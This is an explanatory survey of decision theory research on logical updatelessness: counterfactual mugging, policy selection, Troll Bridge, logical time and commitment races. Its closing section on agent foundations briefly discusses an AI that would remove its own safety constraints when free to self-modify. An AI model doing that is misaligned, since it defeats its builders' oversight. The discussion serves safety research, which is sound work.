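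Because a universal inductor has a proper probability distribution every day, conditioning never produces figures like 1,200%. It also has a set of beliefs from before it learned any theorems. Garrabrant used these beliefs to design an updateless agent with two parts. One part proves theorems, and the other chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every list of theorems the first part might produce. The second part chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to the universal inductor, without conditioning on the theorems. The agent then looks up the action for the list the first part produced.

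The agent doesn't choose "pay even if the list shows that the digit is even", although this setup resembles the updateless recipe with theorems in place of observations. Garrabrant's explanation is that a universal inductor models uncertainty about which theory is true, while the mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation will output. You can be unsure whether a string describes arithmetic and still be certain what a program for the digits of pi would print.

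A short program can print the digits of pi forever. A program that prints thousands of digits of pi and then departs from them needs roughly the same code plus instructions about where to depart. In the limit, a universal inductor, like standard theories of prediction, gives more weight to strings that shorter programs can print. Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits and each bit halves a string's weight. After a long run of pi's digits, the inductor will give the altered string about a millionth of the weight it gives pi. If the next digit of pi is even, the policy of paying is then worth about 0.000001 × $10,000 − $100, or −$99.99.

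The agent therefore refuses to pay, even if nobody has told it that the string is related to arithmetic. The random theories of Demski and of Fallenstein and Christiano had a similar fault, because accepting the axioms made the digit certain. Garrabrant came to think that work on distributions over complete theories had mostly been a distraction from studying computations. A commenter replied that nobody had cared about complete theories for their own sake. In the commenter's view, an oracle had seemed a useful stand-in for a long computation and had been one, but it was now time to move on.

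A universal inductor might not provide a single natural prior, even for questions that the theory leaves open. Garrabrant asked, but did not answer, whether the limits of any two universal inductors always stay within some constant factor of each other. If they don't, two updateless agents built this way could start with probabilities for the same string that differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

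### Paying when it costs nothing

*Doubts about Updatelessness* tests a universal inductor on a small version of the mugging, in which Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided that the agent would have paid on 0. The agent has seen a long run of earlier digits and uses the inductor's limiting probabilities, which are those the inductor would reach if it could run forever.

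If *p* is the probability it gives to the digit's being 1, the policy of paying is worth

2 × *p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

dollars. The agent therefore chooses to pay if *p* is above one third. Since the earlier digits have made it nearly certain of the later one, *p* is close to 1 when the digit is 1 and close to 0 when the digit is 0. The table uses 0.999 and 0.001 as examples, and assumes that Omega predicts the policy that the agent has chosen.

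| True digit | *p* | Value of paying | Policy | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | +$1.997 | Pay if asked | +$2 |
| 0 | 0.001 | −$0.997 | Refuse | $0 |

The agent agrees to pay only when it is almost sure that Omega will never ask. Omega asks for money when the digit is 0, but the agent has already decided to refuse. If half of the digits are 1s, the agent gains an average of $1 a game, while an agent that always pays gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. The contributor who wrote the post at first called this "the best outcome", because the agent wins real money from Omega and wastes none on unreal worlds.

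Such an agent is not logically updateless, however, because its policy depends on what it knows about the digit, and it never hands over the dollar. It follows the plan Nesov rejected, which is to find out the digit first and agree to pay only if the prize is real.

As before, the plan fails if Omega also changes the agent's own reasoning about pi. The altered agent will have a *p* of about 0.001 and will refuse, so the real agent will get nothing even when the digit is 1.

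If Omega misses some of the traders' calculations, the result depends on how the agent happens to work, as with the transparent and obscure agents. The contributor concluded that updatelessness is hard even to define for a universal inductor. Its prior already relies on true facts about mathematics, and nobody can cleanly separate those facts from the rest.

A reader of the post objected to the calculation because no inductor can predict a digit that is distant enough, and the puzzle is supposed to be about questions the agent can't settle in advance. The contributor's claim holds for the limiting probabilities, but no program ever reaches them. On any given day, some digits are too distant for the inductor to have computed, and it should eventually learn to give them a *p* of about one half.

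With *p* at one half, the policy of paying is worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = $0.50, so the agent adopts it whichever way the digit turns out. It will then pay when the digit is 0, as long as it still follows that policy after calculating the digit. Policy selection is one way to build such an agent, using an inductor that has run only briefly to choose the policy for one that has run much longer.

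## Can a less informed version of the agent choose the policy?

A logical inductor remains uncertain about a distant digit until it has run for long enough. In 2017, Demski proposed an agent that uses a briefly run inductor to choose a policy for how to act on the conclusions of a longer-run one. Demski sketched this idea in *Predictable Exploration* and developed it as *policy selection* in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

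### How the two stages work

The agent faces a long series of decision problems and can run its inductor for *n* steps on the *n*th one. Its designer picks a function *f*(*n*) that grows much more slowly than *n*, such as the logarithm of *n*. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs as input and returns an action. In problem *n*, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for *f*(*n*) steps.
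2. Using the beliefs it has reached, it estimates how much utility each program on a list would earn, and picks the best one.
3. It keeps running the inductor until it has done *n* steps.
4. It gives the new beliefs to the program it picked and takes the action that the program returns.

In problem 1,500,000, the agent picks its program after 20 steps (the base-2 logarithm of 1,500,000, rounded down) and then runs the inductor for about 1.5 million steps.

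After 20 steps, the inductor may have no sensible beliefs about problem 1,500,000 in particular. The agent therefore considers an unspecified problem *x* that has the same early stage. If *m* stands for *f*(*n*), it picks the program *p* that maximizes

E*ₘ*[U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and the agent uses *p* in problem *x*],

where E*ₘ* is the expected value according to the beliefs reached after *m* steps. In the example, *x* could be any number from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. Demski doesn't expect this vagueness to do much harm, because the program can look at the actual problem when it runs.

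The program can be as simple as "take whichever action the late beliefs rate highest." This leaves nearly all the computation to the longer-run inductor, and it works well when nobody is predicting the agent.

Like the agent in Garrabrant's games, this one explores by using a random program from the list on rare occasions. In the five-and-ten problem, if it wrongly expects to get nothing for taking the $10, it will eventually take the $10 while exploring and correct its expectation.

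Garrabrant's bonus example showed that an agent that experiments unpredictably learns only what happens when others don't predict its action. In Newcomb's problem, it needs to learn what happens when Omega expects it to take one box. With policy selection, the experiments need to be unpredictable only to the early inductor. A stronger predictor can still predict when the agent will try taking one box, and it fills the box, so the agent learns that taking one box pays.

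The agent tries out whole programs instead of single actions because of games like the prisoner's dilemma. If it experiments by predictably cooperating, the other player can exploit it, and it learns to defect. It could instead try a program that Demski calls NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other player cooperating. This rewards the other player for cooperating. Demski thinks two agents might settle near this strategy, but not exactly on it, because each could gain by cooperating a little less than the other.

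The list of programs has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast. Suppose it contains thousands of programs that are all worth $0, and the inductor's estimates are wrong by up to $10 either way. The agent will pick a program that it overrates, expecting nearly $10 and getting nothing. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can detect that the top-rated programs are repeatedly worth less than estimated and make money by betting against them, which corrects the estimates. Demski thinks some rate of growth probably works, but didn't calculate one.

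### Results in three games

In logical counterfactual mugging, the early inductor assigns probability 1/2 to the digit being even, so the agent picks a program that pays. The inductor later computes that the digit is even, but the program ignores this result and pays the $100. If the early inductor can already determine that the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay.

The result also depends on Omega's method. If Omega edits the agent but misses its late beliefs, the agent's best program pays only if those beliefs favor "odd", so the agent never pays.

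In the straight bet, the early inductor's beliefs imply that using the digit is better than accepting blindly. The agent therefore picks a program that accepts only if the digit is odd according to the late beliefs, and it declines. Policy selection thus passes both tests for a theory of logical updatelessness. It also handles both offers on the same day, because one program can use the digit for the bet and ignore it for the mugging.

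The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler approach, in which the agent looks for muggings at the start and commits to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. Demski also doubted that you can sort all information into facts to use and facts to ignore, and thought it better to ask how the agent's action should depend on each fact.

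In "agent simulates predictor", Omega can run the inductor for many more than *f*(*n*) steps, but for fewer than the agent can, so it can work out which program the agent chooses but not everything the agent computes afterwards. The early inductor can predict that Omega will respond to this choice, so the agent picks a program that takes one box.

The best program depends on how Omega fills the box. Suppose it puts in $1,000,000 whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box. The agent can then take both boxes almost 5% of the time, which earns it up to $50 more on average. If Omega instead puts in $10,000 for each percentage point of confidence, taking both boxes 1% of the time costs $10,000 and gains only $10, so the best program always takes one box.

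A proof-based agent can't easily copy this method. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains that the agent would have to stop thinking early enough for Omega to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that Omega's predictions are sound. No length of proof is likely to meet both conditions. A logical inductor doesn't have to prove that Omega's axioms are sound, because it can learn from experience to trust them.

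### The price of choosing early

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it works only if the designer chooses *f* well, and it gives no principled way to do so. A slower *f* makes the agent pay on easier digits but leaves it with poor early beliefs for longer. If *f*(*n*) = log₂ *n*, the early inductor doesn't reach 100 steps until problem 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The favorable results hold only in the long run, so we can conclude little from them about any particular problem an agent might face.

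Some facts are hard to keep from the early inductor. Demski imagines an agent whose creator runs it only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If the agent picks its program before it can tell whether it exists, it picks one that plants flowers. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor some basic facts about the agent from the start. The inductor could then infer early on that the agent exists, and the agent would have no reason to plant anything.

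Policy selection also falls short of the reflective consistency that people wanted from updatelessness. A program that would prefer to be replaced by another can sometimes use the late inductor to estimate what the other program would do, and do that. But the agent can't think for longer about which program to pick, because it has already committed to one. Demski wanted an agent that could keep reconsidering its policy without conflicting with its earlier self, and doubted that this approach would lead to one.

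### Troll Bridge

Slowing *f* down doesn't help with the Troll Bridge problem, which Demski's post credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. The agent can stay where it is for a payoff of 5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 10. But if it crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

If the agent starts out expecting the bridge to blow up, it will cross only when exploring, and the bridge will blow up each time it does. An agent with better initial beliefs also seems to learn not to cross, because of an argument that uses Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

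1. Suppose the early inductor has seen a proof of P.
2. If it has run for long enough to take proofs into account properly, it values crossing at less than 5, so the agent picks a program that stays.
3. The agent can now cross only by exploring. If it does, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, so P is true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The axioms can prove this, so by Löb's theorem they prove P.
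5. The early inductor sees the proof, and from then on the agent crosses only when it explores.

The agent gets 5 almost every time, although it would get 10 by deciding to cross. In the similar problem where a spurious proof makes an agent take $5 instead of $10, exploring corrects the mistake, but here it makes the false expectation come true. A slower *f* only delays the result, because the early inductor will eventually find the proof as long as *f* keeps growing.

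Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested that a trader built to get the agent to cross, starting with 90% of the market's money, might keep the price of a safe crossing high enough that the agent always crosses. Demski replied that this trader would lose all its money if the inductor assigns probability 1 to any statement as soon as it has a proof, but he was less sure about other kinds of inductor.

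*Passing Troll Bridge* examines this possibility and concludes that Demski's kind of inductor probably does fail. The standard kind can apparently fail too. Once a proof of P appears, a trader can bet on P without risk, so the standard algorithm doesn't limit how much it can bet. That trader can therefore outbid Christiano's wealthy trader, and the agent doesn't cross the bridge.

The post then limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, based on its worst possible losses so far. The wealthy trader now buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they become too cheap. The agent rarely explores, so nearly all of these shares pay out, and the trader's opponents lose too much money to stop it. The agent would therefore keep crossing even if P were proved. Step 2 of the argument then fails, so the axioms no longer have to prove P.

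This fix assumes that proofs about failed crossings don't arrive sooner than proofs about successful ones, and it relies on an unproved result about gamblers who keep making bad bets. The modified algorithm isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it, though the post argues that it keeps all the useful properties. The post calls the fix "horribly hacky" and expects that a proper solution won't use exploration.

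In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski later suggested that the agent should separately estimate what would happen if it crossed and the probability of an explosion given that it crosses. The two estimates would agree in real situations but could differ in hypothetical ones like Troll Bridge. Demski had not yet built an agent that works this way.

### Choosing a program to become

Dai had proposed choosing programs instead of actions in a January 2011 email, later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In Dai's example, two updateless agents, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma once. A has 10¹⁰⁰ steps to decide and B has vastly more. While deciding, B is likely to simulate A and learn A's choice. B then treats that choice as fixed and defects.

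Dai thought that A should rewrite itself as a program called K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both of them turn into K within a certain time. B can work out that A will defect unless B also becomes K. If B does so in time, both cooperate, so B has a reason to become K even after it has simulated A.

A UDT2 agent considers every program it could become and how long to think before becoming it. It regularly pauses its mathematical reasoning to evaluate which program would be best to become now. One option is a program that continues the reasoning and repeats this evaluation later.

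The time an agent takes to decide matters because a predictor may respond to it. Dai describes an Omega that simulates you for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the opaque box only if you have decided by then to take just that box. You have 10²⁰⁰ steps. If you use them all before deciding, the opaque box will be empty even if you take only that box.

Dai believed that UDT2 also solves "agent simulates predictor", but later became dissatisfied with it. When Christiano asked how policy selection differs from UDT2, Demski answered that policy selection has a precise definition and UDT2 doesn't. UDT2 is also fully updateless, while policy selection is only mostly updateless, and *f* controls how much. Demski didn't know of any problem that policy selection solves but UDT2 would be expected to get wrong.

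### Averaging over many problems

Before policy selection, Demski tried a different approach in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. It assumes there is a reliable way to work out how much the agent would have earned with another strategy. The agent has a fixed, finite list of strategies and faces a sequence of similar problems. Each time, it calculates what each strategy would have earned on average so far, and switches only if another one is ahead by more than a small margin.

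Suppose the sequence consists of muggings that use successive digits of pi. Always paying does better on average than always refusing, so the agent learns to pay. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average is at most slightly below that of the best strategy on the list. The proof requires the averages to converge and the effects of early mistakes to fade. If an early decision has permanent effects, the agent won't take them into account.

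The result depends on the sequence. If the sequence includes only muggings in which the digit is even, paying loses $100 every time, so the agent refuses. Yet the same mugging, with the same digit, could belong to either sequence. Demski compares the sequence to a prior because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for.

Demski says one advantage of policy selection is that it doesn't require an arbitrary sequence. This is only partly true of the formula above. It judges a program by how it would do across all the problems that share an early stage, so the early inductor's expected value for paying still depends on what those other problems are like.

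### Asking an earlier self

Neither of Demski's proposals lets the agent ask its earlier self about a situation that the earlier self hadn't considered. This problem was one of the main obstacles when Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, tried to find an updateless algorithm that a computer with limited power might be able to run.

The number of policies is also a problem. Suppose an agent makes ten observations, each with two possible results, and chooses between two actions after each one. There are 1,023 situations before the last observation, so even counting only those, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* therefore looks for small changes to the agent's action in its current situation that would improve the whole policy, instead of trying to find the best policy.

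When the agent judges a change, it uses its current beliefs for the ordinary consequences of its action. For effects on situations it now knows it isn't in, it uses the beliefs of its most recent earlier self that didn't yet know whether it was in them. In the mugging, that self is the agent just before it worked out the digit. The agent therefore doesn't choose its policy at a fixed stage such as *f*(*n*).

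The earlier self can't have written down its beliefs about every question that might come up, and a standard logical inductor can't easily add the missing ones later. *UDT1.01* lets the earlier self think about a new question for a time proportional to the question's length. If Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi, the earlier self gets only about as much extra time as it takes to read the question. The agent pays because its earlier self can't calculate the digit in that time.

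If Omega asks for money because 206,892,346 is even, the agent refuses, because its earlier self can immediately see that the number is even. The agent also refuses if Omega takes months to name the billionth digit as the "1 + 1 + 1 + …" digit, because that leaves enough time to calculate the digit.

To make this possible, Diffractor orders sentences by length. A trader that bets on a sentence may look only at the prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, from the same day or earlier. The earlier self can then work out the price of a sentence without first finding the prices of infinitely many longer ones. The trader can use its remaining money to bet on longer sentences, so it can bet on as many sentences as it can afford.

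Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's page lists only the first five. They describe some of the algorithm's assumptions. It is meant for a restricted class of environments, because no agent can do well in every environment. It also assumes that a later action usually has only a small effect on what an earlier self can expect. Otherwise the agent might follow its earliest and worst beliefs forever.

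Diffractor couldn't get a logical inductor to meet the second condition. Traders can push up the price of a claim about a distant effect by betting only a few cents, so an early self may believe that nearly everything it does later is important. Diffractor suggests making traders bid in auctions, where they would have to put up a substantial sum for each such claim, but hadn't worked out how to do it. The hotel also causes a new problem, because Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to adopt the algorithm involves bets on short sentences that depend on the prices of longer ones, which the rules forbid.

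Even with the hotel, an early self's beliefs about extremely long sentences will be worthless. A trader that goes very high to correct those prices has to wait a very long time to get its money back, so on most days it will have none left to bet. Diffractor suggests that the agent ignore its earliest selves on such questions and ask a later one.

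## How much should an agent compute before it commits?

Policy selection fixes a policy after *f*(*n*) steps, and *UDT1.01* consults the most recent self that hadn't yet worked out the digit. Under either design, only some calculations finish early enough to shape the policy, and changing which ones do can change whether the agent pays Omega.

### Logical time

Whether a result comes before or after your commitment depends on whether you take it into account when you choose your policy, not on when it was calculated. Omega may have calculated the digit years before you heard of the game, and your policy can still be independent of it. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) therefore orders computations by *logical time*, in which one computation is later than another if it can use the other's result.

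In Demski's chess example, you consider moving your bishop, play out the game in your head, find that you lose, and move something else. The imagined game never takes place on the board, but your actual move depends on it, so the move is logically later than that game. Similarly, an agent that calculates the digit before deciding whether to pay Omega makes a decision that is logically later than the digit. A logically updateless agent tries to choose its policy at a point logically earlier than the digit.

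One of the people who coined the term illustrates it with Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take you to town only if you are going to pay on arrival. If the driver has already caught you lying about this, repeating the promise won't help, because you are still the person who lied. You have to show that you have since taken account of how that conversation ends, which would make you logically later than the liar. You also have to show that thinking during the ride won't make you later still and lead you to conclude that you no longer have a reason to pay.

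To predict someone's choice, you try to be logically later than the choice. Two agents that try to predict each other therefore compete to be later. They can learn about each other from smaller versions of the same game, including versions in which both have had less time to think. Demski concludes that even a game played only once is a repeated game in logical time. Two agents who see it this way could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma by copying what the other did in the smaller versions. But repeated games also have many bad equilibria, including some in which both players nearly always defect, and Demski knows of no general way to avoid them.

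#### Ordering theorems by the length of their proofs

Demski also gives a toy model in which a program proves every theorem of some theory in order of proof length, shortest first. A theorem's logical time is the point at which the program proves it. "2 + 2 = 4" comes early, and "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" comes much later, because its proof requires a long calculation. An agent that chooses its policy partway through knows the theorems proved so far and is uncertain about many of the rest.

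A predictor with stronger axioms seems to break this order, as in the proof-based version of "agent simulates predictor". The agent places Omega's prediction before its own choice, so it concludes that the choice can't affect the prediction. But Omega can use its stronger axioms to find a short proof of what the agent will choose, and it bases the prediction on that proof. The prediction and the choice depend on each other, so each seems to come after the other. The agent would do better if it acted as though it controlled the prediction, but its axioms are too weak to prove this.

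Demski attributes the loop to logical time having two dimensions in this model, since one party can search through longer proofs while the other has stronger axioms. For logical inductors the two dimensions merge, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. An inductor that has run only briefly can still predict a far more powerful agent by looking at what similar agents do in similar problems. But it always has some chance of being wrong unless it runs the agent's whole computation, so the agent's actual decision adds a little information that the prediction lacked, which is enough to break the loop. Predicting with stronger axioms is also risky, because those axioms might be inconsistent.

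Demski calls logical time an informal "intuition pump" and doesn't want anyone to formalize it, except by working out how some mathematical facts depend on others. That would require a theory of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different, which nobody has. The toy model avoids this problem only by fixing an order of proofs in advance, and a different theory would give a different order. When a reader questioned the name, Demski replied that it brings out the paradox that logical truth is timeless, but any system for proving things has to prove some before others.

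### Too early or too late

An agent that fixes its policy early in logical time will be uncertain about the digit and can agree to pay, but its beliefs about everything else will also be poor. If it thinks longer to improve them, it may learn the digit. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski observes that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which an updateless agent should avoid.

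Sometimes an agent can stop computing after it understands the offer but before it knows the digit. Suppose it has to analyse a program to find out whether it faces a mugging or a straight bet, and the analysis takes a million steps while calculating the digit takes a billion. An agent that fixes its policy after ten million steps will recognise the mugging and pay. If the analysis takes a billion steps and the digit only a million, an agent that works on both questions at once will know the digit long before it understands the offer. It will then pay only if it adopted a rule like "ignore the coin in any mugging" before it knew that it was in one.

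An early stage of the agent could choose to wait. Demski points out that deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later. But to use this option well, the early stage has to know how poor its beliefs are, and there are almost no guarantees about a logical inductor's beliefs after a short run. Ideally, the early beliefs would allow for everything that later computation might show, so that a policy chosen early would respond well to all of it. When Demski wrote the post, nobody had found a way to construct such beliefs.

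An updateless agent also needs a prior, which will include whatever mathematics it knows when it starts up. *Policy Alignment* describes an AI that starts up with the first million digits of pi in memory and wants to help a person who knows no more than a hundred. If Omega uses the 10,000th digit, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 by the person's prior and −$100 by the AI's. The two can therefore disagree about whether to pay even if both are updateless and want exactly the same things. An updating agent doesn't have to choose between priors like these, because it needs only its current beliefs. In *Coherent Care*, Demski counts the need for a prior as a disadvantage of the updateless theory.

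People can also commit too early. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that this hadn't been possible.

### Can an agent learn the digit and leave it out?

Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues in the 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. The agent needs some procedure for making that decision. If the procedure depends on all the facts, it depends on the digit, so an agent that has found an even digit may decide to use it and refuse to pay. If the procedure ignores the facts, the agent is choosing by its earlier beliefs, which may be poor. Soto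 concludes that no procedure gives the agent the full benefit of both learning facts and ignoring them.

The trade-off disappears if you know exactly where a fact will matter. If you would only ever use the parity of the trillionth digit of pi to answer a quiz question, you could commit to calculating the digit for the quiz and then forgetting it, so you still wouldn't know it when Omega came. Or if you knew which mugging to expect, you could commit to paying in that one and use the digit everywhere else. The difficulty Soto raises is that agents usually don't know which situations they will face or which facts will help. The same question comes up for the hundredth digit, the tenth digit, and whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

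Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and helped to develop functional decision theory, replied that an updateless agent can still learn. For such an agent, learning means responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. "You should never need to remain ignorant of anything", Yudkowsky wrote, unless a perverse agent punishes you specifically for having learned it.

Soto agreed, and admitted that the post had caricatured updateless agents as scared of information. But an updateless agent has to decide in advance which actions should depend on which facts, and it can't change its mind later. According to Soto, no rule for making this decision works for every prior. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and they have to decide before doing the thinking that might show them their mistake.

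Yudkowsky is right that knowing the digit does no harm once the agent has chosen its policy. An agent that has settled on "pay in muggings, and use the digit in straight bets" can calculate the digit whenever it likes, and refusing to do so would only lose it money in the bets. Nesov's account, in which the agent chooses the policy first and applies the knowledge afterwards, also implies that calculating the digit is safe. This fully answers the worry for an agent whose prior covers everything it might learn, such as the Bayesian agent that writes a complete table of actions before it observes anything.

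Soto is right that agents face a tradeoff when they have to think to find a good policy. To work out where a digit of pi might be useful, an agent has to do some mathematics, and in doing so it may learn the digit before it has chosen a policy. If it stops before then, it may overlook a situation where it should have used the digit.

A commenter suggested that information should never hurt an agent, because the agent can always do what its ignorant self would have done. This requires the agent to work out what that self would have done, perhaps in a situation it never considered. The same commenter was surprised that an agent could end up with a predictably bad result. Soto answered that the agent can't predict it, because the agent has chosen the best policy according to its own prior. A prior can allow for some of its own mistakes, but Soto doubts that any agent's prior contains enough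 to justify a permanent commitment.

### Computing what the predictor holds fixed

An agent that knows how Omega makes its prediction can sometimes work out how much to compute. In the example from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, you agree to pay $1 if a bit is 0 in exchange for $2 if it is 1. A hint that is right 75% of the time raises your average payoff from $0.50 to $0.625, provided Omega holds the hint fixed.

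We can treat an unfinished calculation as a hint that becomes more accurate as the agent does more work. If the hint is right with probability *r*, paying only when it is 1 is worth

0.5 × [2*r* − (1 − *r*)] = 0.5 × (3*r* − 1)

dollars, as long as Omega holds it fixed. If Omega changes the hint along with the bit, the policy is worth −0.5 × (1 − *r*). The table gives the results for several values of *r*.

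| Hint is right | Always pay | Pay only when hint is 1, hint held fixed | Pay only when hint is 1, hint changes with bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.25 | −$0.25 |
| 75% | $0.50 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| 90% | $0.50 | $0.85 | −$0.05 |
| 100% | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0 |

If Omega holds the hint fixed, you should use it once it is right more than two thirds of the time, and it is worth improving until it is perfect. If the hint changes with the bit, you should always ignore it, and following even a perfect hint would only make you refuse to pay whenever Omega asks.

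These figures fit the post's advice to learn everything Omega will hold fixed before choosing a policy. The argument for that advice resembles the usual proof that free information can't hurt. For each value of the hint, you can pick the policy that does best given that value. On average, this can't be worse than using one policy for both values, because you could pick the same policy each time.

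The argument assumes that your reward depends only on the policy you chose for the hint you actually saw. If Omega imagines a different hint, your reward also depends on what you would have chosen after seeing that hint. You then have to choose policies for both hints together, before you see one.

With a digit of pi, your policy shouldn't depend on any partial calculations that Omega will change, but you may not know which those are. Suppose you think there is a probability *h* that it will hold the 75% hint fixed. Paying only when the hint is 1 is then worth

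0.625*h* − 0.125 × (1 − *h*) = 0.75*h* − 0.125

dollars. This is more than $0.50 only if *h* is above five sixths, so you need to be fairly sure of Omega's method before you use the hint. To become sure, you may have to study Omega's program, and if Omega changes the results of that study too, you have the same problem again.

### Adding stages, or letting the chooser learn

In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the researcher Richard Ngo asked why the agent couldn't add another stage. A reasoner that has run for *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps would decide how to use the beliefs reached after *f*(*n*) steps, and those beliefs would determine how to use the ones reached after *n* steps. If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, rounded down, then in problem 1,500,000 the first stage runs for 4 steps, the second for 20, and the last for 1.5 million.

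Suppose the digit takes 15 steps to calculate. An agent with only the last two stages already knows the digit when it chooses a policy, and refuses to pay if the digit is even. With Ngo's extra stage, the agent could decide after 4 steps that the next stage should ignore the digit in muggings. But to do this, the agent needs sensible beliefs about muggings after only 4 steps.

Soto thought extra stages were intuitively an improvement, and had tried some with Demski. Extra stages better protect the agent from using facts it should have ignored, but the earliest stage makes sillier decisions, and the designer still has to choose how fast *f* grows. Demski had asked for a principled way to avoid both the chaos of early beliefs and the knowledge that an agent should ignore. Soto replied that an agent's beliefs are chaotic when it has updated on too little, and that it has unwanted knowledge when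 it has updated on too much. It could avoid both every time only if it already knew what to update on, and to know that, it would need either a lucky prior or a lot of thinking, which means updating on everything.

Soto didn't rule out a choice of *f* that works well for the problems we face. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless might give up control to entities that we don't think exist, while one that updates too much might miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere that reason as it does.

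Soto also suggests treating the early chooser as a small agent that keeps learning, but much more slowly than the large agent that follows its advice. The large agent may keep to a policy, such as paying in muggings, for a very long time before the small one changes its mind. Policy selection already works somewhat like this, because *f*(*n*) keeps growing. If the digit takes 50 steps to calculate and *f* is the base-2 logarithm, the chooser can't calculate it until problem 2⁵⁰ (about the quadrillionth). Until then the agent pays, and afterwards it refuses if the digit is even.

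The slow chooser can therefore correct a bad policy, which a fully updateless agent can't. But the slow chooser also ends good policies. Given its odds, the early chooser expects each later refusal to give up $4,950 on average, so it would want to stop its successor from changing the policy. Soto thinks any problem this approach can't solve is unsolvable in principle.

### Racing to commit

The pressure to choose early is stronger when several agents face it at once. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other should swerve, so each wants to commit first. Kokotajlo calls this a *commitment race*, and explains that the race depends on what the agents have learned about each other when they commit, rather than on the time at which they commit. Even thinking about your opponent can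 put you at a disadvantage, because you may work out that they have already committed, and then you should swerve. Suppose that winning is worth $10, swerving $0 and crashing −$100. Committing to drive straight is then worthwhile if you think there is more than about a 91% chance that the other driver will swerve. If both drivers start out 95% sure of this, they both commit and crash. Demski describes two updateless agents in this position as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". If they thought for longer, they might realise that they are both reasoning in the same way, but neither wants to still be thinking when the other commits.

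## Why do agent foundations researchers count this as unsolved, and what do they propose instead?

Most people who have tried to design a logically updateless agent have worked in *agent foundations*, a research program that began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers study what it would mean for an agent to reason and decide well when it is part of the world it reasons about, and other agents may therefore be able to inspect and predict it.

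Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out an early research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted some of the theory worked out before AI smarter than people is built, because tests can't show how it will behave in situations that nobody thought to test. Their example was Claude Shannon's 1950 work on computer chess, which described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible games. Nobody can run that search, but it defines what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to define a good decision in the same way. They listed decision theory and logical uncertainty as separate topics, and counterfactual mugging on a logical coin involves both.

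### Why not let the AI fix itself?

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein explain why designers can't rely on a causal agent, which judges an act by what it brings about, to fix its own flawed decision theory. Such an agent changes itself only to handle problems that begin after the change. Suppose it is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Before the copying, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, it sees no reason to, because changing itself won't change the copy.

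This leaves the agent exposed to anyone who has its old source code. For example, a blackmailer might have a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release the virus only if it can tell from the old code that the agent will pay. The agent now gets a chance to make itself refuse all such demands. It reasons that the blackmailer is studying the old code, which the agent can no longer affect, and that if the virus comes, paying will be cheaper than refusing. So it turns down the chance, and in one model of the case it would give up $49 million to avoid the change.

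An agent that updates on its own calculations has a similar flaw. Before it calculates the digit, it would want to become an agent that pays Omega, but afterwards it wouldn't. So what it becomes depends on which calculations it has finished when it can first rewrite itself. Someone who had proved the original program safe might learn little about its replacement from the proof.

Researchers say a property *tiles* if an agent that has it would keep it when free to modify itself or its successors. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, Demski argues that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are effectively in a fight with it. Demski also tests theories of rationality by whether they tile, and finds that most existing decision theories don't.

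### From logical inductors to Soto's report

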